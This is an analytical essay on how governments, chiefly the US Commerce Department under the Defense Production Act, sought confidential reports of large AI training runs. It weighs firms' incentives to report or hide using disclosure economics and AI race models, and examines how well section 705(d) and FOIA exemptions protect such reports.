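# Confidential reporting of AI training runs and firms' fear of leaks to competitors

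## What AI firms were asked to report about training runs, and why they might hide it

Since 2023, governments have asked the companies that build the largest AI models to report facts about how they train them. The request usually depends on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that a company's computers perform while a model learns from data. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) operations, or roughly 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion).

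Companies plan how many operations a training run will use months before it starts, so an authority can ask for this number before there is a finished model to test. A *reporting threshold* is the amount above which a company has to report. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by an American law firm, describes a compute threshold as "a proxy for a model's capabilities". It is a loose proxy because a company with better methods can train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

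Thresholds can also apply to hardware. A *computing cluster* is a group of machines networked fast enough to work on one training run together, and regulators measure its size in operations per second. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, or 100 exaflops in the units used by Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), would need about 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that developers were buying in 2024. At its theoretical peak, it would complete 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. At 40 percent of peak, which is closer to what real training achieves, it would take about a month.

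A firm could avoid reporting a large training run by splitting it into successive runs below the reporting threshold, each starting from the parameters the last one produced. It could also avoid reporting a large computing cluster by spreading the machines over several sites, with links between them too slow for the sites to count as one cluster.

### From the executive order to an unfinished rule

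The United States was the first to try to compel companies to report these facts. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, had to describe their current and planned training activities. They also had to report who held the model weights (the parameters of a trained model), how they protected them, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. Anyone who acquired or built a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

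The job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It later called this a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release that announced a permanent version. BIS published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, on September 11 and gave the public a month to comment.

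BIS based its legal authority on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President demand information from industry for national defense. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that agencies had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of an industry, including a BIS study of the AI industry in 1994. Requiring ongoing reports with no end date was new. Some Republican officials and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected that the Act was meant for emergencies and military production. Bullock thought the objection was reasonable as a policy argument but legally weak, because Congress had widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times.

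President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, while the rule was still a proposal, so no court had to settle the matter. Months later, the department's regulatory agenda still listed the proposal under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). By the summer of 2026, a law firm's summary of a newer agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, included it among neither the pending nor the withdrawn rules, though this is weak evidence because the summary is selective. As far as public records show, BIS has neither finished the rule nor formally withdrawn it, and the quarterly reports never began.

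The revocation ended the President's instruction to collect the reports, but the power to collect them comes from the Act. Most of the Act's authorities were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but the administration was still invoking it that October, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported. A later administration could try to collect the reports again, and the European Union and California have meanwhile introduced their own reporting duties. The 2024 proposal is still worth reading closely because it specifies what BIS would have required firms to report, when, and under what promise of confidentiality.

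### What the rule would have required

Firms would have had to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or the acquisition or development of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and internal links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS counted one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations. The order had set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but BIS left those models to a separate survey.

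BIS also changed the order's interim definitions in ways that affected whether a firm could avoid reporting by splitting up its machines or its training. The order had counted a cluster only if its machines were in a single datacenter. BIS dropped that condition, so a firm with fast links between sites could no longer avoid reporting a cluster by spreading it across them. But BIS counted the operations in a training *run*, whereas the order had counted those used to train a *model*. The BIS definition of a run covers "any process by which an AI model learns from data", including fine-tuning, but does not tell firms to add successive runs together. A company that wanted to stay below the reporting threshold could have argued that each stage of training was a separate run.

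A company would email BIS every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, to say whether it was carrying out either activity or planned to within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct a notice or answer that BIS found incomplete, and 7 days to clarify something if BIS asked. A company that had reported once and then had nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven further quarters. Bullock notes that noncompliance could bring civil and criminal penalties.

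Companies would have provided most of the information in their answers to BIS's questions. BIS said that these questions had to address the subjects in the order but "may not be limited to" them. The proposed text does not explicitly require companies to report the exact training compute of a run, though BIS could have asked for it. Anyone who read the notice alone would still have learned that a particular company planned to start a run above 10^26 operations, or obtain a very large cluster, within six months.

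BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential under section 705(d) of the Act. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. As of September 2024, the agency had an email address but no settled plan for keeping the answers safe.

### Hiding from whom?

A firm can keep its training compute secret from the public, its competitors or the government. Publishing the figure reveals it to all three, but a firm that doesn't publish it can still tell one without telling the others.

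A company whose comment on the rule contained business secrets had to file two versions, a confidential one for BIS and one for the public docket, so that BIS could see what rivals and newspapers could not. BIS encouraged companies to scan a paper copy of the public version, because readers can sometimes recover text from under a digital redaction. The leading developers were similarly already sharing some safety information with the government voluntarily, Bullock reports, and none of those that commented on the rule objected to mandatory reporting as such. This is weak evidence against the idea that they wanted to tell the government nothing, because companies have every reason to sound cooperative when they write publicly to their regulator, and they choose what to share when sharing is voluntary.

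A firm might advertise the size of its new cluster to impress investors and still be reluctant to give BIS the results of its red-team tests. Competitors may also know more than the public does. Many developers rent their machines from cloud companies that train models themselves, so a rival may have a fair idea of the size of a run that outsiders can only guess at. A firm's decision to leave training compute out of a published paper therefore doesn't show what it would tell an agency in confidence.

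### The possible motives

There are six plausible reasons a firm might withhold a training report. Whether a promise of confidentiality could help depends on whom the firm is hiding from, which varies with the reason.

| Motive | Hiding from | Would a promise help, if the agency kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative cost: the staff time and legal work of preparing the report | No one | No |
| Follow-on regulation: further questions, duties or restrictions that the report may bring | Government | No |
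| Leak loss: the profit the firm would lose if competitors learned what the report says | Competitors | Yes |
| Theft by foreign states: spies could use details of clusters and their security | Foreign governments | Only if the agency's computers are secure |
| Lawsuits: plaintiffs could use dates, plans or test results against the firm | The public | In part, depending on what courts can obtain |
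| Export-control exposure: the report may show that a model needs an export license | Government | No |

Paperwork is the easiest burden of reporting to estimate. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year, "aggregated across all new respondents", and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. If there were only five, each would spend 1,000 hours. These figures may be too low, since an agency has some incentive to estimate low and questions with no fixed limit could well take longer than BIS expected. But even if the reports took ten times as long, each of 15 companies would need only about two full-time employees, and BIS described all of these companies as "well-resourced". The paperwork therefore seems unlikely to make such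 a firm hide a training run.

A more serious worry is that reporting would lead to further regulation, and BIS gave grounds for it. BIS wanted the reports partly to judge "whether action is needed" to make the defense industry's products safe and secure. Supporters read the proposal much as a worried firm would. Bullock, for example, called the rule "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models" and argued that BIS would learn how to use the reports by collecting them.

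Export controls are a special case of the same worry, and events since 2024 have made it more concrete. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted the export of model weights above a compute threshold. Under such a rule, a firm that reports its training compute also reveals whether it needs a license. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but according to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule was still legally in effect a year later. On June 12, 2026, the department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export of its Mythos and Fable models. The letter applied even to access by foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By the end of that month the department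 had authorized release to certain trusted partners. There is no sign that a training report prompted the letter, but any developer now deciding what to tell the department knows that it can restrict a single company's model by letter. Keeping reports secret from outsiders would not ease this worry, because the department that receives them also imposes the controls.

Leak loss would come from a competitor seeing the report, not from BIS reading it. A rival would find the six months of plans in a quarterly notice more useful than a record of finished runs. A promise of confidentiality addresses this danger, but whether it changes what the firm does depends on whether leak loss is the larger motive and whether the promise removes it. A firm may fear its competitors far more than its regulator and still withhold the report because it doubts that the agency can keep a secret. An outsider could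 not distinguish that firm from one that was hiding from the regulator.

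## A model of the choice between reporting and hiding

A firm may stay silent about a training run because it fears its competitors or because it fears its regulator, and these two kinds of firm should react differently when the terms of reporting change. Predicting their reactions requires a theory of when a firm benefits from staying silent, which economists began to develop in the early 1980s.

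### Why silence looks bad, and when it pays anyway

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explained the basic result with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can say nothing, or something vague, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the claim. Suppose the label says "at least six". A seller with seven apples would have earned more by writing "at least seven", so buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. The seller foresees this and puts the true number on every box.

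Economists call this result *unraveling*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains how it works with many sellers. The seller with the best news discloses it, which makes silence look a little worse, so the seller with the next-best news discloses too, and so on until nobody is silent.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of his examples was a regulated firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact the firm withholds is very unfavorable, and the firm's best response is to disclose everything. This result requires that communication cost nothing and that the decision-maker can tell when the firm is withholding something.

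Some of these conditions fit AI developers. A developer knows its own training compute, and everyone knows that it does. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, so a regulator has some reason to believe what a developer reports. The regulator has more trouble telling when a developer is withholding. A company below the reporting threshold owes no report, so a silent company could have nothing to report or be hiding something. This ambiguity would help an obscure newcomer more than a famous developer, since so few companies were above the BIS thresholds.

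The apple story fits less well here because all of Grossman's buyers want more apples, but a developer's audiences may differ on what counts as good news. An investor may welcome a very large training run, while a regulator worried about dangerous models would be less concerned by a small one. If a developer says nothing, a skeptical investor should assume the run was small, and a skeptical regulator should assume it was large.

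Disclosure also costs a firm something when competitors can see it. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added this cost to the theory. Zhu's slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, describe his model, in which disclosure lowers the firm's value by a fixed "proprietary cost" and the manager withholds any news below a threshold.

The apple example shows why. Suppose that every number of apples from zero to 100 is equally likely, that buyers pay $1 per apple, and that a label costs the seller $10. Sellers with 20 apples or fewer now leave their boxes unlabeled. Buyers know this and pay $10 for an unlabeled box, the average value of its contents. A seller with 25 apples does better with a label, which leaves $15 after its cost, while a seller with 15 apples would keep only $5 and does better without one. Because an unlabeled box might now hold anywhere from zero to 20 apples, buyers can no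 longer assume it is empty. If a label cost more than $50, no seller would use one.

*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. A training report is proprietary in this sense if competitors could use it to take the firm's business. Verrecchia's firm bears the proprietary cost every time it discloses, because its competitors see whatever it tells the market, whereas a firm that reports in confidence bears the cost only if the report leaks.

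### The two sums

Confidential reporting also removes the pressure that drives unraveling, because investors and customers never see the report and so can't think less of a firm for failing to file one. The firm reports because hiding is troublesome and risky. It decides by comparing the total downsides of reporting with those of hiding.

A firm that reports expects to pay

A + R + pL

where A is the administrative cost, R is the expected cost of follow-on regulation, L is the leak loss, and p is the probability that the report reaches competitors. A firm that hides expects to pay

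S + qF

where S is the cost of concealment (for example, the time lost by training over slow links between sites), q is the probability that the authority finds out, and F is the penalty, including the damage to the firm's reputation. The firm hides when the first sum is larger than the second.

R and L include only what the report adds. Regulation the firm would face anyway isn't part of R, and a leak of a cluster's size adds nothing to L if competitors already know it.

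A promise of confidentiality lowers the probability of a leak from p0 to p1. It does not change R, because the regulator still reads the report. The promise is therefore worth (p0 − p1)L to the firm. It changes the firm's choice only if hiding costs more than reporting with the promise but less than reporting without it. Otherwise the firm would report even without the promise, or hide despite it.

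Some illustrative numbers help here. Take A as $67,000 a year, which is 333 hours of work at $200 an hour, using the BIS estimate of the hours for each of 15 firms. The other figures are invented. Let concealment cost $10 million a year, let R be zero, and let the expected penalty qF be close to zero. The firm is indifferent between reporting and hiding when

p = (S + qF − A − R) / L

This break-even probability is about 10 percent a year if a leak would cost the firm $100 million, and about 1 percent if it would cost $1 billion. A firm facing the larger loss would hide unless it believed that the chance of the agency leaking its report was below about 1 percent a year.

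Now suppose that a promise of confidentiality cuts the probability of a leak from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Hiding still costs $10 million.

| Leak loss (L) | Follow-on regulation (R) | Cost of reporting without the promise | Cost of reporting with the promise | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | $5.1 million | $0.6 million | Reports either way |
| $1 billion | $0 | $50.1 million | $5.1 million | Reports only with the promise |
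| $100 million | $15 million | $20.1 million | $15.6 million | Hides either way |
| $1 billion | $15 million | $65.1 million | $20.1 million | Hides either way |

The promise is worth $45 million to the firm with the larger leak loss, whether or not it fears regulation. But when R is $15 million, even a perfect promise would not get this firm to report. Reporting would still cost about $15.1 million with p at zero, against $10 million for hiding. The government could get the firm to report by raising the expected penalty by more than $5 million, for example with a one-in-ten chance of catching the firm and a penalty of $51 million. It could also make concealment more expensive or give the firm less reason to fear what follows a report.

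The result is very sensitive to S. If a firm could stay below the reporting threshold by calling each stage of training a separate run, concealment might cost only $300,000 in legal advice. With a leak loss of $1 billion, the firm would then hide if it put the chance of a leak above about one in 4,000. Few agencies could credibly promise a lower chance than that, so closing the loophole would matter more than strengthening the promise of confidentiality. However, setting qF near zero makes hiding look too attractive, because many employees know about a large training run and any of them might tell the authority.

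The model also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. A young company that might not survive the larger loss would care more about leaks than the model implies.

### How the motives would show in what firms do

If a firm mainly fears leaks, it should accept confidential reporting and resist public disclosure of the same facts. It should bargain over how many officials can read the report, whether it is stored on a networked computer, and whether officials could read it at the firm's offices without taking a copy. It should also prefer to report finished training runs over planned ones.

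If a firm mainly fears follow-on regulation, it should resist both confidential reporting and public disclosure, and better encryption wouldn't reduce its resistance. It would bargain over the reporting threshold, the list of questions and what the agency may do with the answers. It would be more willing to report to a body that has no power to regulate it.

Most firms probably have both motives to some degree, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where only one thing changes. If a firm drops its objections after an agency improves its security, the firm was worried about leaks. If the firm drops them when the same report goes to a different recipient with equally good security, it was objecting to the original recipient.

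This test would be harder to interpret if the firm doubted the promise, or if the regulator also bought AI systems from the firm's rivals. An official who had read the firm's plans could use them when negotiating with a rival, which would hurt the firm competitively even if nothing leaked. A firm worried about this would object to reporting to that regulator, and its objection would look like fear of regulation. One way to check is to see whether the firm would report to a regulator that buys nothing from its competitors.

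Publicity can also bring regulation, since news stories about an enormous training run might push legislators to act. In that case, confidentiality lowers R a little as well, and a firm that fears regulation would prefer confidential reporting to public disclosure, just as a firm that fears leaks does. Whether a firm still opposes confidential reporting is therefore a better sign of its motive than whether it prefers it to public disclosure.

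A firm that willingly reports in confidence but refuses to publish may have a reason other than fear of competitors. Bond and colleagues, whose research the CLS Blue Sky post summarizes, modeled risk-averse firms that don't know what their audience wants to hear. Such firms can prefer silence because it makes their payoff depend less on the audience's tastes, and they disclose less when the rules require disclosure to be entirely public. An AI company that worries about how investors, activists and plaintiffs will each interpret its training compute could behave this way even if it had no competitors.

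Firms' stated motives are weaker evidence than any of this. A firm that wants to avoid regulation can easily tell the regulator that it needs to protect its trade secrets, which is a more respectable reason.

### Is secrecy between rivals good for society?

When a firm's information leaks, its competitors gain part of what the firm loses, so a government that cares about everyone doesn't automatically have a reason to prevent the leak. It might have one if knowing about rivals' progress made developers more reckless.

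In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report that became a journal article in 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued that it often would. They modeled teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

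A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

The model has three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give disaster probabilities of zero, 33 percent and 42 percent respectively. A real developer knows its own capability, so a confidentiality rule can at most reduce the probability from 42 to 33 percent.

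That difference arises because a team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. The ranking can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the formulas give a 78 percent chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they know everyone's.

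Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this setup but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model two states develop a dangerous military technology, and state i wins with probability

e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

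They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when races are highly decisive. In a case with high enmity (0.9) and μ = 1.44, public knowledge became more dangerous once decisiveness (m) reached about 6. Below that, closely matched rivals have less to gain from cutting corners, and rivals who discover they are far apart compete less.

The paper illustrates both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, which could not see the real number, thought it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik is the opposite case, in which a public success showed the Americans that a rival was just ahead, and they sped up. These cases make the mechanism easier to picture, but they were chosen to fit the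 model. The model also covers only invention, while the missile buildup was a race to produce weapons as well as to invent them.

Whether AI companies should see each other's training reports therefore depends partly on how decisive they think their race is. A company that comes second can still sell its models, and a somewhat larger training run does not guarantee a better product. Both facts suggest that openness is safer. But a company might believe that the first developer to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead. It would then treat even a small lead as decisive, and learning that a rival was close could make it more reckless.

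Competitors may not relax when they learn they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development that was faster and paid more. Opponents' behavior and the fear of falling behind helped drive unsafe choices, beyond what participants' attitudes to risk could explain. The experiment varied the maximum risk but not what participants knew about each other, so it doesn't show whether secrecy would have reduced unsafe choices.

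The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues let each competitor choose its safety level only once. Real developers train one AI system after another and can respond to their rivals, which makes an agreement to slow down possible. This became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to let safety research catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies voiced support.

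Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied whether two firms could sustain such restraint without a government. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Each firm may keep to the pace of safety research if it expects the other to do the same and knows that cheating would restart the race.

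Secrecy weakens this threat. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden for some time, the firm can cheat and build a lead of (1 − g) times that delay before its rival notices. If g is one half and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. When the danger of disaster is low, firms race no matter how short the delay is, and when it is high enough, they can sustain restraint no matter how long the delay is. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain restraint only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator embedded in the company.

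Faster news isn't always better, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop for good but worry that their rival is irrational and will never stop. If news travels fast, each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up the news can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once. In one numerical example, news then has to travel about four times faster still before a firm is willing to stop first and count on its rival to follow.

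Confidential reporting falls between these cases, because the government knows each firm's progress but the other firms don't. It would preserve whatever safety comes from rivals' ignorance of each other, but it would not by itself help them slow down together, since that depends on each firm finding out when the other has cheated. An authority that held both firms' training reports could tell each firm whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing the size or date of any training run. Its promise of confidentiality would have to allow this.

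## What the Defense Production Act promises about confidentiality

A promise of confidentiality can change a firm's decision only by making a leak less likely. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act makes some kinds of leak a crime. But the clause is short and dates from 1950, sixteen years before Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Its protection for an AI developer therefore depends heavily on newer laws and on court decisions about other industries.

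### Section 705(d), clause by clause

The confidentiality clause in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* covers information that the government obtains under section 705 if the President deems it confidential or the supplier asks for confidential treatment. A firm that asks doesn't have to prove that the information is a trade secret or that a leak would harm the firm.

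However, only the firm that supplies the information can request confidential treatment. If a cloud company reported a cluster that it had built for an AI developer, the developer would have no right to request it. The clause also does not cover information that a firm shares voluntarily, outside section 705.

Once the clause applies, nobody may publish or disclose the information. Section 705 doesn't define "publish" or "disclose", and it doesn't restrict how officials use what they read. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could rely on a training report when it drafts a new rule or decides that a model needs an export license. On its survey page, BIS assures companies that their individual answers won't affect their eligibility for government funding, but it gives no such assurance about regulation.

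The President can lift the protection by determining that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Finding that publication would be useful isn't enough. But the Act defines national defense to include energy production, homeland security and space, and section 705 doesn't require the President to warn the firm, hear its objections or give reasons.

Anyone who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A firm that willfully fails to report faces the same maximum penalties. The maximum fine for failing to report was $1,000 until Congress raised it in 1992.

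The maximum fine is probably higher than $10,000. A general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, allows fines of up to $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for an organization at this grade of offense, or twice the gain or loss from the crime, unless Congress has specifically excluded the offense, which it has not done here. Even so, an official tempted to leak probably worries more about prison and a ruined career than about the fine. A firm that ignores a request also risks more than the fine, because BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it, and the judge can punish further refusal as contempt.

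### How BIS applied the clause to AI reports

BIS implemented section 705(d) in a 2015 regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, under which it deems every answer to its industry surveys confidential, whether or not the company requests confidentiality. Companies may still request it, although BIS called this "likely to be redundant" in the Federal Register (2015). An AI developer would be wise to do so anyway, because a later administration could amend the regulation to stop deeming answers confidential, but it could not cancel the right to request confidentiality that firms have under the Act.

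According to the 2015 rule, an executive order delegated the President's power to lift the protection to the Secretary of Commerce, who delegated it to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the head of BIS. The official who runs export controls can therefore also decide that the national defense requires releasing a firm's report.

BIS distinguished "confidential" in this regulation from the national security classification of the same name. A training report would not automatically get the security clearances, approved safes and separate networks that protect classified documents. A company could not protect itself by giving totals where BIS asked for specifics, since BIS treats such an answer as inadequate. It also could not omit information because of a nondisclosure agreement with a customer or supplier.

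In the introductory explanation to its 2024 AI proposal, BIS wrote that 702.3 would cover all information submitted under the new rule, but the proposed paragraphs on what to report and when do not repeat this. That leaves a small doubt, because 702.3 protects answers to a "survey", which the regulations define as a request for information, and a firm would have sent its quarterly notice without waiting for a request. BIS clearly meant to protect the notices, and a firm could have removed the doubt by asking for confidential treatment in each email. In July 2026, part 702 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still did not include the proposed AI section.

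Publishing statistics without revealing any one company's data is harder. BIS uses its surveys to write studies of whole industries, and a total from hundreds of companies reveals little about any one company. But BIS expected at most 15 companies to report on AI. If only two had clusters above the reporting threshold and BIS published their combined computing power, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

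A similar problem would arise if BIS wanted to tell each of two developers whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace of development, because even a yes or no would disclose something about the other's report. Section 705(d) has no exception for disclosure with the supplier's consent, so BIS would be safest with both firms' agreement and a national-defense finding.

### A request under the Freedom of Information Act

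A company could file a FOIA request for a rival's training reports, or have a law firm file it to keep the company's name off the request. BIS could refuse only under one of FOIA's exemptions.

Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records that another statute protects, if that statute leaves officials no discretion over withholding them, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of matter to be withheld. A statute passed since late 2009 must also cite the exemption, but this requirement doesn't affect the Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause, which dates from 1950.

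Section 705(d) very probably qualifies under Exemption 3, although there is no well-known court ruling on it. The closest precedent is *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that Exemption 3 covered the Commerce Department's export licensing files. The court held this even though the statute protecting those files let the Secretary of Commerce release information in the "national interest", a looser exception than the one in section 705(d).

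Section 721 of the same Act, on foreign takeovers, explicitly exempts companies' filings from FOIA. A requester could cite it to show that Congress knew how to write a clearer exemption, but the comparison is weak because FOIA did not exist when Congress wrote section 705(d). A better argument is that section 705(d) lets the President choose what to "deem" confidential, which is exactly the discretion that Exemption 3 is meant to exclude. This argument is much weaker once the firm has asked for confidential treatment, because officials must then withhold the report unless they make a national-defense finding.

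Section 709 of the Act exempts regulations under the Act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which include FOIA (section 552). That exemption doesn't cover training reports, because they are records rather than regulations.

If Exemption 3 failed, BIS could use Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information. The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The lower courts applied an old test that required release to cause "substantial competitive harm." The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

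Section 705(d) and the regulation assure firms of confidentiality, but Exemption 4 covers only information that the firm itself keeps secret. If a company had advertised the size of its new cluster, Exemption 4 would not cover that figure, though it could cover the dates of training runs the company had never announced. Since 2016, an agency using Exemption 4 has also had to foresee some harm from release, unless another law forbids the release. Section 705(d) therefore protects a firm better than Exemption 4 alone.

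### When officials want to release a report

The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. Chrysler was trying to stop the government from releasing data about its workforce, and relied partly on the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, operations or finances without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal.

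The Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gave Chrysler a right to sue. However, a company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful agency decisions, including a release that violated the Trade Secrets Act. An AI developer could bring the same kind of suit and also cite section 705(d). The exemption in section 709 doesn't prevent this, because the rules on judicial review are in sections 701 to 706 of title 5. The developer would usually have time to sue, because under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally notify a company before they release its confidential commercial information in response to a FOIA request.

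A change of administration would not by itself end the protection. When President Trump revoked the AI executive order in January 2025, companies' answers to BIS's 2024 survey stayed confidential because the Act protected them. A hostile administration could end the protection by having the Under Secretary find that secrecy was harming the national defense. A firm could challenge that finding in court if it learned of it in time, but judges usually defer to the executive branch on such questions.

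### Congress, other agencies and the courts

Section 705(d) does not mention Congress. Courts have generally read laws against disclosing business secrets as still allowing disclosure to congressional committees. In *Exxon v. FTC* (1978), for example, the federal appeals court in Washington did not let oil companies stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving their trade secrets to Congress. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress either.

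A paragraph that Congress added to section 705 in 1953 and repealed in 1992 complicates this reading. It protected old price-control data from both the public and other agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. A firm could argue that Congress would not have written those exceptions unless a ban on disclosure normally covered its own committees. The government could reply that Congress named other agencies when it wanted to keep data from them, and the surviving clause does not name them. The government's reading seems more likely to prevail, especially for committees. If a senator read a training report aloud in a hearing, the Constitution's protection for legislative speech would prevent the senator's prosecution.

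BIS's surveys almost inherently involve sharing between agencies, because BIS conducts them at the request of other agencies and chooses the respondents together with the requesting agency. The 2024 proposal in the Federal Register lists the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA among those that have requested such studies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, when one agency shares information with another, the penalties for unlawful disclosure also apply to the receiving agency's staff. The legal protection therefore continues after a report is shared, but each transfer adds people who can disclose its contents and computers that someone can break into.

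A plaintiff in a lawsuit may not need the government's copy of a training report, because a court could probably order the AI developer to hand over its own. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a law keeping census answers confidential did not protect the copies in a company's own files. Congress amended the census law the next year to protect those copies, but it never added a similar provision to section 705. If a court orders a developer to hand over its report, a judge can still limit who sees it.

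### Carelessness, theft and former officials

The criminal penalty applies only to willful violations. An official who emailed a report to the wrong company, or posted it online with a redaction that readers could remove, would not normally commit a crime under section 705(d). The Trade Secrets Act doesn't contain the word "willfully", but at least one appeals court has required proof that the employee knew the information was confidential. The most likely result of an honest mistake is internal discipline.

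Breaking into a government computer is already a crime, and section 705(d) adds little deterrence for a hacker working for a foreign government that will never hand them over. General federal law requires agencies to protect their computers, but section 705 sets no security standard of its own and does not require BIS to encrypt training reports or store them offline.

A former official who told a new employer about a rival's plans could still face prosecution, because section 705(d) applies to "any person". In this respect it is stronger than the Trade Secrets Act, whose wording fits current employees better than former ones. But a violation would be difficult to prove, because someone who remembers that a competitor plans an enormous training run in the spring can advise a new employer to hurry without explaining why.

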